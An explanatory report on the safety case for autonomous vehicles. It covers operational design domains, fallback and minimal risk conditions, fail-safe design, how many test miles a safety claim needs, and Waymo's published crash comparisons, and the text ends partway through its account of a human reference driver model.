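# Limits of testing, fail-safes and operational design domains: lessons from autonomous systems in safety-critical use

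## What operating limits, fail-safes and testing are meant to guarantee

Autonomous systems in safety-critical use are machines and programs that carry out a task without continuous human control in settings where a mistake can injure or kill. Examples include robotaxis, flight-control software, delivery drones and programs that screen photographs of the eye for disease. Developers cannot check such a system against everything it might meet, so they rely on three safeguards. They restrict where and when the system may operate, give it a safe way to stop or hand over to a person, and test it before release.

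Operating limits, fail-safes and testing depend on one another. Test results hold only for conditions like those tested, so operating limits have to keep the system within those conditions, and fail-safes have to produce a sensible response when it reaches their edge. Aviation applies the same reasoning to an aircraft's flight envelope, and medicine applies it to a device's intended use. Road-vehicle engineers have defined the vocabulary in great detail, so the discussion below uses their terms.

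### Levels of automation

SAE International, a professional body of engineers, publishes the usual source of terms for road vehicle automation, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. J3016 defines levels of automation from 0 to 5 by how a person and a system divide the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens on it, but not choosing the destination.

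At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 a system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both. At both levels, a human driver still watches the road and supervises throughout. From Level 3 up, the system performs the whole driving task while switched on, and SAE International reserves the term automated driving system (ADS) for these levels. A person in a Level 3 car need not supervise but must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human within set conditions, and a Level 5 system could drive on any road that a typically skilled person could manage.

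A feature's SAE level of driving automation expresses a design intention. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International considers it impossible to specify a set of tests that would verify it. The level defines what the user and the system are each supposed to do, but does not guarantee that they will do it. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep at the wheel, for example, is still the "fallback-ready user" in SAE terms. J3016, the SAE document that defines the levels, imposes no requirements; legal duties come from regulators.

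### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function", in SAE International's phrase. The conditions can concern place, road type, weather, time of day and traffic. One example in SAE's J3016 is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. A feature has a single ODD, which can contain many conditions, and works as designed only while all of them hold.

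A level number is a poor guide to technical difficulty unless the ODD is also known. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind physical barriers. A Level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, needs far more capable technology. SAE International notes that a manufacturer may set an ODD's limits with revenue or risk management in mind, as well as technical capability.

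*Road Vehicles* (2023), standard 34503 of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out a format for writing an ODD. It has three top-level headings: scenery elements, which stay in one place; environmental conditions, which include weather, light and data connections; and dynamic elements, meaning other traffic and the vehicle itself. A hypothetical robotaxi service might declare the following ODD.

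| ISO 34503 heading | Condition | Sample ODD for a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Area | One mapped zone of 40 km² in a city centre |
| Scenery elements | Road types | Distributor roads, local roads and parking spaces; no motorways or slip roads |
| Scenery elements | Speed limit | Roads with a limit of 50 km/h or less |
| Environmental conditions | Weather | Rain below 2.5 mm an hour; no snowfall; visibility of at least 150 m |
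| Environmental conditions | Hours and light | 6 a.m. to midnight; after dark, only streets with working lamps |
| Environmental conditions | Connectivity | Mobile data coverage along the whole route |
| Dynamic elements | Other traffic | Cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians; no trams |
| Dynamic elements | The robotaxi | Up to 50 km/h on dry roads and 35 km/h in rain |

Under ISO 34503, a developer who lists a broad condition in such a table accepts everything it covers, so "rain" with no figure would include a cloudburst. A zone likewise includes everything inside it that the developer does not explicitly exclude. The sample table has no entry for a flooded street, for traffic lights without power or for a police officer waving cars through a junction. Under ISO's rule, all three are inside the ODD, and the operator has in effect claimed that the robotaxi can handle them, perhaps without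 anyone having considered them.

People easily confuse the declared ODD, the conditions the vehicle can detect and the conditions it meets. ISO distinguishes the "target operational domain", the real environment where an operator means to deploy the vehicle, from the "current operational domain", the environment around the vehicle at a given moment. ISO accepts that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything in the target environment, so it wants developers to build in fallback manoeuvres for when the vehicle leaves its ODD.

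The weak point in applying an ODD on the road is detecting actual conditions. Suppose the sample robotaxi has a windscreen sensor that detects rain but not its rate. In a downpour of 10 mm an hour, the vehicle is outside its declared ODD, but its software does not register the exit. The flooded street, by contrast, is within the ODD because the declaration does not mention flooding, and the cameras may not distinguish deep water from wet tarmac. ISO describes comparing declared and current conditions as essential to the decision to stop or hand over, yet it excludes monitoring requirements from the scope of ISO 34503.

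The boundary of an ODD is also less sharp in practice than in its written definition. In an example from J3016, a Level 3 feature whose ODD requires visible lane lines crosses a short stretch where the lines have worn away by using a digital map and following the car ahead. This does not count as an ODD exit. When the lines vanish again for longer, the ADS asks the human to take over. The software thus determines, during the drive, when a departure from the written conditions is serious enough to act on.

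### What should happen at the edge

Fallback is what a person or a system does when the system fails or leaves its ODD. For example, a car on a motorway may run into thick fog, which its driving feature's ODD excludes.

At Level 2, the driver is always the fallback. If fog sets in, the driver has to notice it, judge that the feature no longer suits the conditions and take over at once, possibly without warning. The feature may keep steering for as long as it can detect lane lines. SAE International expects Level 3 and 4 features to monitor their own ODD limits and prevent operation outside them, and explicitly contrasts them with Level 1 and 2 features.

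At Level 3 the handover has a fixed order:

1. The ADS detects that it is about to exceed an ODD limit.
2. It issues a "request to intervene", early enough for the user to respond.
3. It continues to drive for at least several seconds.
4. The user takes the controls, and either drives on through the fog or brings the car to a stop.

If the user does nothing, the car may have a last-resort feature that stops it in its lane with the hazard lamps on. SAE International calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and treats it as a function of the vehicle, separate from the fallback. Some Level 3 systems can also pull over on their own when there is an empty hard shoulder, but a Level 3 classification does not guarantee that they can do so everywhere.

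At Level 4, the ADS may alert anyone in the driver's seat, if the car has one, that the motorway feature is about to reach its limit. That person is a passenger and may be asleep. If nobody takes over, the ADS must perform the fallback itself and stop the vehicle in a suitable place.

Robotaxi companies also use remote assistance, in which a person responds to requests for information from the vehicle or suggests a path while the ADS continues to drive. J3016 gives the example of a vehicle that stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, identifies the object as an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. In remote driving, by contrast, the person steers and brakes in real time. Remote assistance is meant to let a trip continue, so it cannot replace the vehicle's own ability to stop.

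Operating limits and fail-safes can depend on each other. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) consider a vehicle that reaches roadworks outside its ODD and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. Halfway along, the mobile connection drops. The operator can no longer control the vehicle, and the ADS is in conditions it was not designed for, so neither can be relied on to stop the vehicle properly. J3016 has no rule for a lost connection outside the ODD. The researchers propose that a vehicle with remote help should go only where it can still stop itself without that help. Their paper is a preprint, and they have worked the proposal through on an example but not tried it on a fleet.

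### Why a stopped vehicle is not always a safe one

A Level 4 vehicle's fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The minimal risk manoeuvre is the movement that brings the vehicle to this condition. Under this definition, a vehicle may stop in its current path, leave the active lanes first, or drive itself back to a depot.

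These outcomes carry very different risks. A car stopped in a fast lane is an obstacle to everyone behind it, and its occupants may step out into traffic. Several of the roadworks researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle following. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time and concluded that, on their assumptions, the manoeuvre could be unsafe. Brettin and colleagues distinguish a "minimal risk condition" from a "safe state" because the least risky state within reach may still carry more risk than people accept. They add that a vehicle that halts without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop somewhere harmless.

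People disagree about whether a stop in a live lane should count as a minimal risk condition. A January 2022 post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society proposed splitting the term in two. The "attainable" condition is the best the vehicle can reach given every constraint, including damage to its own automated driving system (ADS). The "expected" condition is what it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, whatever the state of the ADS. If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, both conditions are a stop in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may only be able to stop where it is, but the expected condition is still a stop on the hard shoulder, so the ADS has failed to reach it.

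The argument for the split is that if the minimal risk condition is merely whatever a given system can manage, a system that can only stop in its lane always achieves it. Any car that reliably stops when its user fails to respond would then qualify as Level 4, and Level 3 would cease to exist. The post concedes that engineers cannot always say where the ADS ends and the rest of the vehicle begins, since a brake actuator, for example, could belong to either, but the objection to J3016 still holds. When a company says its vehicle "achieved a minimal risk condition", readers can conclude that the vehicle stopped, but not how much danger the stop created.

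### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe system responds to a foreseen failure by entering a state that its designers judge safe, usually a stop. The idea is much older than driverless cars, and the railway track circuit is its classic example. Engineers divide the line into sections and send an electrical signal through the rails of each one. At the far end a receiver, in the simplest version a relay, detects the signal and reports the section as vacant. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal from the receiver, so the section shows as occupied. A power cut has the same effect, and so, in general, does a broken rail. Because the equipment must receive a signal before it reports clear track, the foreseen failures all hold trains back.

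A train can stop safely because the signals behind it are supposed to hold the next one. Roads have no such protection, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop, so designers turn to fail-operational systems, which keep working after a failure, perhaps with reduced function. In two small examples from J3016, one Level 4 vehicle loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup to reach a minimal risk condition, and another loses a computing module and switches to a spare. These backups help only if the same event does not disable them too. If the backup supply also fails, the ADS cannot perform its fallback, and the vehicle can at best stop in place. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly independent parts, or many vehicles, at once.

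Even a track circuit can fail dangerously, by not detecting a train that is there. In *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the crash of 22 June 2009 near Fort Totten station to the electronic modules of one circuit. The modules had begun to produce a stray oscillation that mimicked the valid track signal, so the circuit failed to detect train 214. The control system stopped sending speed commands to train 214, which halted, as trains without commands do. According to an NTSB recommendation letter, the system should also have sent the following train, train 112, commands that kept the two apart. Instead, recorded data show that the speed command for train 112, which was running in automatic mode, was zero for about 39 seconds and then returned to 55 mph. Less than a minute later,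 train 112 struck the standing train. Nine people died, including the operator of train 112, whose emergency brake button investigators found pressed. The same loss of detection had caused two near-collisions near Rosslyn station in 2005. The transit authority then devised a better circuit test that would have exposed the fault at Fort Totten, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew of it.

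The fail-safe principle covered the loss of a signal, but not the false signal that the modules produced. Train 214 stopped as a fail-safe response, which left it in the path of the next train.

### Malfunctions and inadequate designs

In a road vehicle, a fault like the one in the track modules would fall under ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety. It covers malfunctions, such as a dead sensor, a computer crash or a program that departs from its specification. Before release, engineers carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm. They rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and how well the people involved could control the outcome. Higher ratings require more rigorous development.

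An automated vehicle can also cause harm when every part works as specified. For example, its camera may record a pedestrian carrying a large sheet of cardboard, but its software may fail to classify the shape as a person. ISO 21448 covers this danger under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses incomplete specifications, sensors and algorithms that perform too poorly for the situation, and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The standard divides the scenarios a vehicle may meet into four areas, illustrated here with invented examples.

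| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A cyclist ahead in daylight, which tests have covered and the vehicle handles | Low sun that blinds the forward camera on one street |
| Unknown | A new kind of bollard that the vehicle happens to avoid | An object nobody considered, which the software misclassifies and the vehicle hits |

Developers can deal with a known hazardous scenario, for example by improving a camera or excluding a street at sunset from the operational design domain. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder because developers must first find them through simulation, track tests and driving on public roads. This search never finds them all, so developers can only argue that the remaining set is small enough. Statistics determine how many kilometres of driving that argument requires.

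ISO makes analysing the operational design domain (ODD) one of the first steps in verification and validation, which gather evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Developers derive test scenarios from the ODD and should test inside it, across its boundary and outside it, where, for instance, the system should refuse to switch on. If the people who define the ODD overlook a condition, the tests will probably omit it too, and nobody will have programmed the vehicle to watch for it.

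### The joint argument and its assumptions

Developers set out the three safeguards together in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, gives the core of the argument for road vehicles. The developer has to show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions of its ODD, where it has passed its tests, that it detects when those conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state, either by handing over to a human driver or by entering a minimal risk condition, such as a stop.

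The argument is sound in form. If its steps are true, the vehicle is acceptably safe wherever it goes, including places that its developers never imagined. But the steps hold only on a number of assumptions:

1. The ODD lists every condition that affects safety. Hawkins observes that none of the published checklists can guarantee this, and that a very detailed description becomes too large to work with.
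2. The tests represent the whole ODD, including its rare events and combinations of conditions that are harmless one at a time.
3. The system detects an ODD exit in time to act on it. At Level 2 the driver has to do so, often without a warning.
4. The person who receives control is awake, understands the situation and has enough time to respond.
5. The fallback still works in the circumstances that triggered it. A failure that blinds the vehicle may also prevent it from finding the hard shoulder.
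6. Stopping is less dangerous than continuing, for people outside the vehicle as well as for those in it.
7. No single cause disables a part together with its backup, or stops a large number of vehicles at the same time.
8. The system in service remains the one that its developers tested, on roads like those of the tests, with staff who know and carry out the checks that keep it so.

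## How much testing would prove a vehicle safe

The most direct evidence that a vehicle is safe is a long record of driving without serious harm. A developer counts its test cars' crashes and compares the rate with that of human drivers. This gives results reasonably quickly for minor crashes but very slowly for fatal ones, which are so rare that a system twice as dangerous as a human driver could easily drive 30 million miles without one.

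### The mileage behind a claim about deaths

Suppose that deaths occur randomly and independently, at a constant average rate of λ per mile. The number of deaths in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of no deaths is exp(−λn). At the conventional 95% confidence level, a developer whose vehicle has caused no deaths can rule out any rate that would have produced that record less than 5% of the time. Setting exp(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, or about 3, so the vehicle must cover roughly 3/λ miles without a death to show that its rate is below λ.

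In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. λ is then 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and the requirement is about 275 million miles without a death. Their hypothetical test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night all year at an average of 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because at the US rate a fleet would have to drive that far before the chance of one death or none fell to 5%.

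Driving 275 million miles without a fatality shows only that the vehicle is probably no deadlier than the average human driver, and stronger claims require far more miles.

| What the developer wants to show about deaths | Miles needed | Years for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, after no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 |
| Rate no higher than the human rate, after one death | 435 million | 20 |
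| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| Rate below the human rate, if it really is 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 |

The developer needs 8.8 billion miles because a Poisson count varies by roughly its square root, so it takes about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%. At the last figure, the developer has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the system were only 5% safer than human drivers, the developer would need more than 200 billion miles by the same calculation. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

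Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the bound takes fewer miles to reach. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the developer needs 3.9 million miles without an injury. This difference largely explains why the evidence from today's robotaxi fleets is strong on injuries but limited on deaths.

### The same limit in aircraft software

Software engineers had reached this conclusion two decades earlier. In a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered programs whose failure could bring down an aircraft. The usual target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/λ rule, testers would have to run a program for three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one computer or 340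 years on a thousand.

Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers fix each fault, but they found that it still needs an excessive amount of testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each failed independently on one flight in 100,000, both would fail on the same flight only once in 10 billion flights. Testers could check the failure rate of each version, but not the combined rate. That combined rate depends on the failures being independent, and teams working from one specification may well make the same mistake at the same difficult point. Ruling out such common-cause failures by experiment would take as much testing as verifying the original claim.

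In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini published *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, which considered how well a program's past running predicts its future reliability. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and the assessor has no other grounds for confidence, the chance that it will run for another x hours without failing is t/(t + x). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of doing so for the next 1,000. To have a 95% chance, it must already have run for 19,000 hours without failing. Other evidence, such as a rigorous development process, can raise these odds, but someone then has to justify how much it raises them. In a later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the levels of reliability that assessors can scientifically justify as "relatively modest".

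*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for validating systems at its most demanding safety level. But another part of the standard acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Road vehicles have an easier safety target than aircraft. At an average speed of 25 mph, the US death rate is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours of driving, roughly 270 times the aviation limit. A very large fleet can therefore come close to demonstrating that it meets the target within a few years, but only by carrying passengers before it has done so.

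### Why old miles lose their value

The calculation assumes that λ is constant, so every mile must come from the same system under the same conditions. In early 2026, Waymo's robotaxis were driving over four million miles a week, according to The Verge Today. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months. Robotaxi software changes often, and a developer that updates it more than once every 16 months never finishes the test on any one version.

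Developers can reply that most of the code stays the same and that they retest whatever they change. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but the 95% figure no longer applies. A small change may affect only parking, or it may alter how the vehicle responds to every pedestrian. Waymo pools miles from all its releases, arguing that dividing them would leave too few for each comparison. It notes that researchers studying automatic emergency braking also group products from several manufacturers. Pooling gives a fair account of the benefit so far, but much less assurance about the latest release.

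Expanding the ODD weakens the link in a similar way. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven relatively little, and the five cities it covers get little or no snow. Miles driven in Phoenix are weak evidence of how safely a vehicle would drive in a Boston winter. Insurers need to quantify how weak that evidence is, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses how to price liability cover when a fleet's operating conditions change.

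Rare events cause a further difficulty. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that dangerous surprises on the road may have a long tail, meaning a huge number of event types that are each very rare but together fairly common. An invented example shows why this matters. Imagine two vehicles that both meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles on average:

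- The first vehicle is vulnerable to ten types of event, each of which occurs once in 10 million miles. After 10 million test miles its developers have probably seen six of the ten. They fix those six, and the danger falls by more than half.
- The second is vulnerable to 10,000 types, each of which occurs once in 10 billion miles. After 10 million miles its developers have also seen about ten surprises, all different. They fix all ten, and 9,990 remain. The danger has fallen by 0.1%.

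Both development teams would report the same crash rate at the start and the same diligence afterwards. Only more driving would show that the second team had achieved almost nothing. Nobody knows in advance which team's situation a real city resembles more closely. ISO 21448 would class the scenarios in the tail as unknown and hazardous.

### Covering scenarios instead of miles

Because most test miles are uneventful, many developers prefer to test scenarios chosen for their difficulty. But the list of scenarios can become too long. If a developer describes each situation by ten attributes, such as weather, light, road layout and the speed of the car ahead, and allows five values for each, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations.

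At one minute per simulated scenario, a thousand computers could run all 9,765,625 scenarios in about a week. But each attribute beyond the tenth multiplies the total by five. Speeds and distances also vary continuously, so tests at 30 and 40 mph may miss a failure at 34 mph. And a condition that nobody listed, such as standing water, appears in none of the scenarios.

Engineers often reduce the number of tests by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. With five values per attribute, this takes at least 25 tests, and usually a few dozen. The method detects failures that occur when two conditions are present together, such as low sun and a wet road. It can miss a failure that occurs only when there is also a cyclist and a faded lane line.

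Even testing every scenario would not produce a crash rate. A vehicle that passes 99.9% of scenarios may be very safe or very dangerous, depending on how often the remaining 0.1% occur on real roads. Estimating the frequency of a scenario that occurs once in 100 million miles requires observing hundreds of millions of miles of traffic, so scenario testing does not remove the need for data on that scale.

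*TeraSim* (2025) tries to estimate crash rates in simulation by generating a continuous flow of realistic traffic instead of fixed scenarios. Its developers ran about 6,000 test episodes on Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times their figure for an average human driver. The simulator gave the software the exact position of every surrounding object and the state of the traffic lights, so the test covered only the part of the program that plans the vehicle's movements. A real vehicle has to get this information from its sensors, and errors in doing so could cause more crashes. The estimate also depends on how closely the simulated drivers resemble real ones. If they cut in too aggressively, or fail to brake when a real driver would, the crash rate is wrong by an unknown amount.

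### Simulation and reconstructed crashes

Simulation is more convincing when it starts from a real event. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them driven with a trained operator behind the wheel. These operators take over when they see danger, which prevents crashes that the developer needs to count. Waymo's researchers therefore simulated what would have happened if the operator had not intervened, and published the simulated collisions alongside the real ones. The Waymo vehicle rear-ended another vehicle in only one event, a simulated one in which the other driver cut in and braked immediately.

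Such a simulation has to model events that never took place. The Waymo vehicle's behaviour is fairly easy to reproduce, since the company can run the same software again. The other driver's behaviour is harder to reproduce, because that person was reacting to a car under an operator's control and might have swerved, braked or done nothing if the software had kept driving.

Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with a simulated Waymo vehicle. According to Waymo, the vehicle avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The 82% is more informative, because a system programmed to obey speed limits and stop at red lights will hardly ever start the kind of crash that a speeding or drunk driver does.

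This evidence shows that the software can avoid many crashes that people have had, but reconstructing those crashes cannot measure how often an ADS would cause new kinds of crash. A human driver rarely stops in a live lane because of an odd shadow, or drives round a fire hose without understanding what it is, so archives of human crashes contain few such events.

### Waymo's fleet record

Driving on public roads without a human driver reveals new kinds of crash, and Waymo has by far the largest published record of such driving. The company's newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. The researchers counted the Waymo vehicles involved in crashes of a given severity, regardless of fault, divided by the miles driven, and compared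 this rate with a benchmark for human drivers in the same places.

Most of the difficulty is in building the benchmark. Waymo's researchers use police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the robotaxis run. They include only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. They weight each area by how much Waymo drives there, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. They also adjust the injury crash count for unreported crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

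Comparisons between a company's fleet and national crash rates also have to count crashed vehicles, not crashes. Waymo illustrates this with national data for 2022, when police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. The second figure is the right benchmark for a single company's fleet, and using the first would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

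Waymo now updates this comparison on a public data hub. By the end of June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The approximate counts below are calculated from the percentage reductions and numbers of crashes avoided that Waymo publishes. The intervals treat the Waymo count as a Poisson variable and the benchmark as exact. Treating the benchmark as exact changes the intervals little because the human mileage is so much larger.

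| Outcome of the crash | Expected at human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Reductions this large cannot plausibly be due to chance. Kusano and colleagues had reported an 85% reduction in serious injuries, with an interval from 39% to 99%, and the additional miles have made the estimate much more precise. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

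These intervals account for chance but not for error in the benchmark, and the benchmark has a large effect on the figures for individual cities. Waymo's own rate of injury crashes varies little, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark runs from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reported reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%) mainly because San Francisco's benchmark is so much higher.

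The benefit also varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo vehicles were in 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. They were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The hub counts crashes regardless of fault, so in many of them another driver may have run into a Waymo vehicle from behind.

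Waymo announced in a September 2026 post that "at least 841 people" avoided injury, but its data don't support the words "at least". The 841 is the gap between the expected and actual number of injury crashes, and the company assumes at least one injured person in each. That gap is a central estimate, not a minimum. It could be about 810 allowing for chance alone, and it would be about 510 without the allowance for unreported crashes, though both figures still support the claim of a large benefit.

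An overall rate can also hide specific defects. While Waymo was building this record, it issued recalls over how its vehicles handled school buses, floods and closed freeway lanes.

### Whether the record supports a claim about deaths

Waymo's fleet has driven 271.3 million miles, close to the 275 million that the simple bound requires, but those miles do not yet support a claim about deaths. The company says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately.

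At the national rate, human drivers covering the same distance would have about three deaths. Even if the fleet had none, an average group of drivers would also have none about 5% of the time. The three Waymo crashes in the most severe category may include a death, and a single death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for this fleet because it includes high-speed rural highways and freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. If people die less often per mile on those streets, the fleet needs more miles to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

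The 95% reduction in crashes with "serious injury or worse" includes deaths. Waymo combines the two so that a system that caused few injuries but many deaths could not appear safe. But serious injuries greatly outnumber deaths, so the combined figure is weak evidence about deaths alone. A fleet with far fewer serious injuries probably also has fewer deaths, especially since its vehicles do not speed and have no human driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone. This is an inference from the causes of fatal crashes, and the fatality count does not yet confirm it.

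Waymo also cites a RAND study that used a model to compare releasing automated vehicles when they are slightly safer than people with waiting years for much safer ones. Early release prevented more harm. This is a serious argument, because people keep driving during every year of delay. But it assumes that the vehicles are already slightly safer, and no developer can show by driving them before release that they cause fewer deaths. Waymo instead bases its release decisions on a safety case and checks them afterwards against the fleet's record.

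### Independent checks and their limits

Most of the studies so far come from Waymo or its partners. The main independent check is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS reported that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It also found 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

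The IIHS researchers had to work around weaknesses in the federal crash data. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report ADS crashes under a Standing General Order. Until an amendment in 2025, this included contacts so slight that no ordinary driver would report them, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. In 41% of the crashes Waymo has reported, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers fail to report around half of their crashes, so comparing the two totals directly makes robotaxis look far more dangerous than they are.

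The researchers removed duplicates and reports that did not describe a real crash on a public road with the automation engaged. For each of the 736 remaining crashes, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and decided that 22% qualified. Only 64 of these involved a driverless Waymo vehicle, so the overall result is sensitive to their judgement. If they had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, the reduction would have been 36% instead of 68%.

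The results also differed widely between cities. IIHS found reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable might explain the San Francisco figure.

IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because the federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of their rates, so it does not need mileage and can include every company that reports. The method cannot show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than people do, since a fleet with a reassuring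 mix could still crash often.

An earlier outside study suggests that Waymo's record is weak evidence of its competitors' safety. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared fleets within San Francisco. Test vehicles with a human safety driver crashed about as often as Uber drivers did. Without safety drivers, Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, had a higher crash rate than Waymo. The driverless rates are rough because the data covered only about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. Still, a good record with safety drivers measures the person and the software together, so it does not establish how the software will perform alone.

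Insurance claims avoid the problem with police reports. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* cites the study's reductions of 86% and 90% compared with drivers of recent models with modern safety equipment. Because claims reflect who had to pay, they are a better measure of the crashes Waymo was responsible for than of all the crashes its vehicles were in. Waymo's researchers took part in the study.

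Streetsblog USA called the human standard used in these comparisons far too low. The average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or reading messages, and a passenger might reasonably want a robotaxi to be safer than a sober taxi driver. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on roads as they are now, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. That is a fair account of the data, but it doesn't show whether a robotaxi is safer than a sober taxi driver.

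Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that Waymo's vehicles use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's benchmark covers the same areas, which partly answers this concern, but it does not adjust for time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. Another objection is that robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt. Waymo's reply seems sound. The company says that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that airbag deployments, which occur whether or not the car is occupied, show a similar reduction.

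Waymo says its figures include crashes in which someone hits a stationary robotaxi but exclude those in which nothing touches it, because police data also leave out untouched vehicles. If a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the comparison omits that crash. The rule applies equally to robotaxis and human drivers, but it favours whichever group stops unexpectedly more often.

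### The Santa Monica collision and the modelled driver

A single crash gives no rate to compare, so companies sometimes compare the vehicle with a model of a human driver. Waymo did this after one of its robotaxis struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. The vehicle was travelling at about 17 mph and, by the company's account, braked to about 6 mph before the impact. The Verge Today reported that the child had minor injuries, according to the child, and that the NTSB began an investigation. Waymo said the child had come out suddenly from behind a tall SUV and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

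Waymo's published reference driver is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". The model places this imaginary driver in the vehicle's position, at the vehicle's speed, estimates when such a person would begin to brake, and calculates the speed at impact.

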